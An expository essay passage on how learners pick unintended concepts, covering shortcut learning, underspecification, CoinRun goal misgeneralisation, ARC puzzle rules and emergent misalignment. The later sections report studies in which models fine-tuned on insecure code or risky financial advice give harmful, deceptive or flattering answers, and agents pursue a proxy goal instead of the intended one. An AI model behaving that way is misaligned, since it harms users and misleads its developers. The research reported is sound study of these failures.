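The essay also retells a story about the US Army, which Yudkowsky says may not be true. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It correctly classified another 100 photographs, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the forest ones on sunny days.

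Like Mitchell, Yudkowsky supports his argument by counting the concepts that fit the examples. But a learner with a suitable bias could still choose the intended concept every time, and experiments have to determine how often trained systems do so.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In the paper's simplest experiment, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions.

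At least three rules fitted the training pictures: one used shape, one used position, and one used the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network had learned the position rule. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have learned that rule, but it could presumably still have counted white pixels.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scans. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so identifying the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia fairly well.

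Networks trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, which determines such things as the starting parameters. On ordinary test pictures, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A network's score on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

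D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out examples but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases where an unintended rule scores better than the intended one. In one such case, a system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so a system that ignored them would have scored worse. In an underspecified problem, the intended predictor would score as well as its rivals, but nothing in the procedure selects it.

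Larger networks trained on more data are more accurate, but they have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a bigger network that had already trained on another 300 million pictures. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures averaged 86.2%, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on pictures with very low contrast.

The same thing can happen when a system learns from rewards instead of labels. In the video game CoinRun, a program controls a character that starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes programs trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the programs could miss it and run to the end of the level. In every training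 level, a program would have earned the same reward whether it was trying to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

A success rate can hide the fact that a system has learned an unintended concept. *CoinRun* (2023) reports on a program that trained on 100,000 levels and then reached the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of new ones, while a baseline program reached it in 55.50%. The trained program did not seek out the coin and kept moving right after passing it. The researchers think its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

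### Why a larger sample may not help

If two concepts agree on every case that can turn up in training, no number of training examples can separate them, as with "green" and "grue" before time t. In CoinRun, a hundred million training levels with the coin at the right-hand end would have been no better than 100,000 for separating "get the coin" from "go to the right-hand end". Held-out levels of the same kind can't separate the two rules either, and a PAC guarantee doesn't help, because it covers only cases drawn from the same distribution as the training examples.

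A few training examples may separate the two concepts. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. If one cow photograph in a thousand shows a cow away from grass, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But a learner that uses grass to recognise cows would still be right about 99.9% of these photographs, so training that tolerates a few mistakes may not change its rule. Geirhos and colleagues say that increasing dataset size by orders of magnitude has not removed shortcuts like this one.

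The variety of training examples can affect what a model learns, independently of their number. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied how many different combinations of facts and text templates language models saw in training, while each fact and each template appeared about equally often. The models needed enough variety to handle new combinations, but too much slowed their learning. A solution that worked for all combinations fitted the training data equally well at every level of variety, but the level affected whether training found that solution and how quickly.

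### Rules from a few demonstrations

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, is a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few demonstrations and apply it to a new grid. Each demonstration shows a grid of coloured squares before and after a change. The target is a function from grids to grids, but the solver still has to choose among all the rules that fit the demonstrations.

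Programs' scores on ARC-style puzzles rose quickly. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91% for people, 52% for the program that had won an ARC competition and 25% for GPT-4 on ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles about 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In 2024, the best program in a new competition solved about 54% of a hidden set of original ARC puzzles. Soon afterwards, a preview version of OpenAI's model o3 solved 76% of a different hidden set, or 88% with more computation. By 2026, the best models had nearly reached the maximum score on the original puzzles, and Chollet and his colleagues had published harder ones.

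In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied which rules the models were using. They gave three models the ConceptARC puzzles as grids of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, and asked for both a solution and a written rule. They compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designer had intended. They also had rules written by people who had seen the same puzzles as pictures.

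| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

The human score counts only first attempts, which is presumably why it is lower than the earlier 91%. The models could also write and run Python programs when they got these scores. Without Python, o3 scored 77.1%.

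In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This rule fit the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This rule also fit the demonstrations, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

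Both rules depend on the order of the colour numbers, which the designers regarded as arbitrary. People who saw the puzzles as pictures had no numbers to sort, so the text format let the models use a relation that these people could not. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they worked from text, but nobody has tested this.

The human figure is also uncertain, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of people's rules for correct answers. If all of those were unintended, the human share would be about 26%, close to o3's. But people's rules were much more likely to mention objects and shapes, while the models' rules were more likely to mention cells, rows and values, which suggests a real difference. A written rule may not reveal how a model reached its answer, but the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

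### Using the same rule in different ways

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models that solve a puzzle can also use its rule in other ways. From the same demonstrations, a model had to do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
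- find a starting grid that would lead to a given result.

On 400 public ARC puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid 84–89% of the time. These three and two other models passed all five tests on 21% to 58% of the puzzles, depending on the model. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, they did so on 1% to 8%. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort.

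Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of the five tests 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The failures also have more than one cause. Beger and colleagues looked at puzzles where a model's program was right on all the original examples but the model made a mistake on another test. On the public puzzles, the program's output differed from the model's wrong answer in about 79% of these cases, so the model had contradicted a rule it could write down correctly.

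In the other 21%, the program's output matched the model's mistake. Such a program fits every original example but differs from the intended rule on the new case, so the model may have been consistently following an unintended rule.

The intended rule isn't always the only reasonable one. In one puzzle, every grid is three squares wide and each row contains one grey square, whose position determines the row's new colour. One group of researchers wrote a program that generates more examples of the same size, while another wrote one that allows wider grids, with each row divided into three regions. Both versions fit the demonstrations. Across the public puzzles, the models' programs were only about 3% accurate on examples from the second group's broader collection of generators. This is only weak evidence against the models, because the demonstrations gave them no reason to expect those extensions.

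A model's results can vary even within one kind of test, when only the grids change. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles with three demonstrations and ten test grids each. They checked by hand that the demonstrations made each rule clear, and corrected the 6.2% of puzzles that were ambiguous or inconsistent. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

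If each grid had an independent 63% chance of success, the model would have solved all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. It therefore seems to have grasped some rules reliably and many others unreliably. We can't tell from the scores whether a failure came from an incomplete rule or from a mistake in applying a correct one.

More demonstrations helped a lot here. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network on only the demonstrations for these puzzles. With three per puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the test grids and all ten grids in 2% of puzzles. With 24, it solved 77.4% of the grids and all ten in 58.3% of puzzles, better than any of the much larger models had done with three. A program generated the extra demonstrations by varying the scenes, so they could rule out partial rules that fitted the first three. The same program made the test grids, so the improvement doesn't show that the network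 would cope with grids of a different kind.

### Narrow training with broad effects

*Fine-tuning* means giving a trained model further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It can change how the model behaves well beyond the task in those examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

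*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

At least two rules fit the financial examples: "give bad advice about money and answer everything else as before" and "give bad advice". They differ only on questions about other subjects, which the fine-tuning data don't include. The people who chose the data may take the first rule for granted, but the second fits just as well.

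Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to obtain the narrow rule. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for changing the size of the training steps over time. No schedule clearly fit the financial data as well as the others while doing less damage elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the closer a model came to fitting its narrow data, the more harmful its other answers became. The search over schedules covered only one model and one dataset, so a narrow solution may still exist. Earlier work that they cite found that training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one.

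A learner that followed the size principle from the number game would have favoured the narrow rule, because a long run of examples all about money would be very unlikely if bad advice could be about anything. But both of these 2026 studies train a model to predict only the answers, so the score that training tries to improve doesn't include how likely the questions were. Similarly, when someone else picks the objects for a learner to label, the choice of objects doesn't count as evidence for a narrower rule. This may partly explain why the narrow rule has no advantage, but it doesn't explain why the models learn the broad one.

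"Give bad advice" is not an accurate description of what the models learn, either. More than half of the fine-tuned Llama model's answers were not misaligned, and Zhang and colleagues found the effect varied a great deal from one question to another. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours had increased.

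For 12 of the datasets, they trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no effect. This suggests that the content of the answers matters more than the subject or the fine-tuning itself. However, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers people had posted to chemistry questions online, and found that even the answers with the most positive votes caused some misalignment, though less than those with the most negative votes.

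Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model picked up in pretraining. Others attribute it to the intentions the data imply, or to properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues note that the explanations rest on different models, data and methods, so nobody can yet compare them properly.

### Cases on which the candidates disagree

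A few well-chosen examples can rule out an unintended concept that a huge number of similar examples would leave possible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment but let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. In most of these training levels, running straight to the end was no longer the same as going to the coin. After training, the program reached coins anywhere in the level.

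To choose such cases, a designer has to suspect which unintended rule the system might learn. Someone who thought of "go to the right-hand end" could move the coin, but a designer who had not noticed that all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days would have had no reason to photograph tanks in sunshine.

Comparing several trained systems can help find cases that nobody thought of. A designer could ask for labels wherever two systems disagree, much as Angluin's learners chose their own questions. D'Amour and colleagues tested their 50 networks on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. Pairs of networks disagreed on 51% of these photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures from the same categories. Finding the disagreements requires no labels, so people could label only the pictures on which the networks disagree.

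Comparing trained systems with each other won't reveal a shortcut they all share. If every program trained on CoinRun runs to the right, the programs will agree even when they all miss the coin.

New cases can be useful before anyone labels them. The 2023 CoinRun paper also tested a method called ACE, which kept learning on levels with the coin in random places but received no reward information there. The paper reports that ACE generalised to the correct goal. A learner can discover from such levels that the coin and the right-hand end are separate things, but it needs some further assumption to choose the coin, because the levels don't show which of the two the designer cares about.

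Varied tests also expose failures more often than one test repeated. *PotARCin* retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tests. Giving it each of the five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it a single test five times did so in 20.2%. The gain is modest and comes from one model, but it required no extra testing.

### Written rules and reasons

A written rule can exclude unintended concepts without an example for each one. "Sort the pictures by shape" rules out position, size and anything else nobody thought to vary, as long as the learner already knows what "shape" means. An explanation can do the same. The learner in Utgoff and Mitchell's calculus example could extend its rule from 5 and 7 to 9 because it had an explanation of why the steps worked.

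OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* method, announced in December 2024, trains a model on the text of its safety policies and teaches it to reason about them before answering. Earlier methods left the model to infer the policies from labelled examples. OpenAI reported that the new method made its models better at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards and also less likely to refuse harmless requests, a combination that greater caution alone would not explain.

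OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in 2025, read a user's written policy each time they classify a piece of text, so the user can change the policy without collecting new labels. However, OpenAI said that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples could still be more accurate. One possible reason is that labels can convey distinctions that people make in practice but never wrote into the policy. OpenAI was reporting on its own systems, and its reports don't separate the effect of the written policy from the effects of other changes.

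A model can also state the right rule and still fail to apply it. When Beger and colleagues (2025) showed models the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models inferred these rules themselves, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well they would follow a rule they were given.

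Words also need interpretation. A solver told to "remove the top and bottom objects" still has to decide whether two touching shapes of different colours are one object or two. A definition of "object" would settle that case, but the words in the definition may be unclear in other cases. Examples can help fix a word's meaning, but then the learner again has to generalise from a finite sample.

Researchers studying emergent misalignment have run into this problem. Many studies ask a language model to score answers against a written description of good behaviour. Domingues and colleagues cite findings that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different model scores the same answers, or when researchers move the threshold for a bad score. They therefore replaced the general description with separate written criteria for each of their eight behaviours, and averaged the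 results from two judges. More specific criteria leave less room for interpretation, but the judges still have to decide what counts as, say, deception.

Yudkowsky doubts that either labelled examples or written definitions can fully convey concepts that depend on human values. He imagines training a machine on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then asking it whether switching off a patient's life support is murder. Ancient Greece had no machines that could keep a patient breathing, so the labels don't reflect the considerations that matter in this case. A definition of death written then would probably have the same gap, because its author would have had no reason to consider such a patient.
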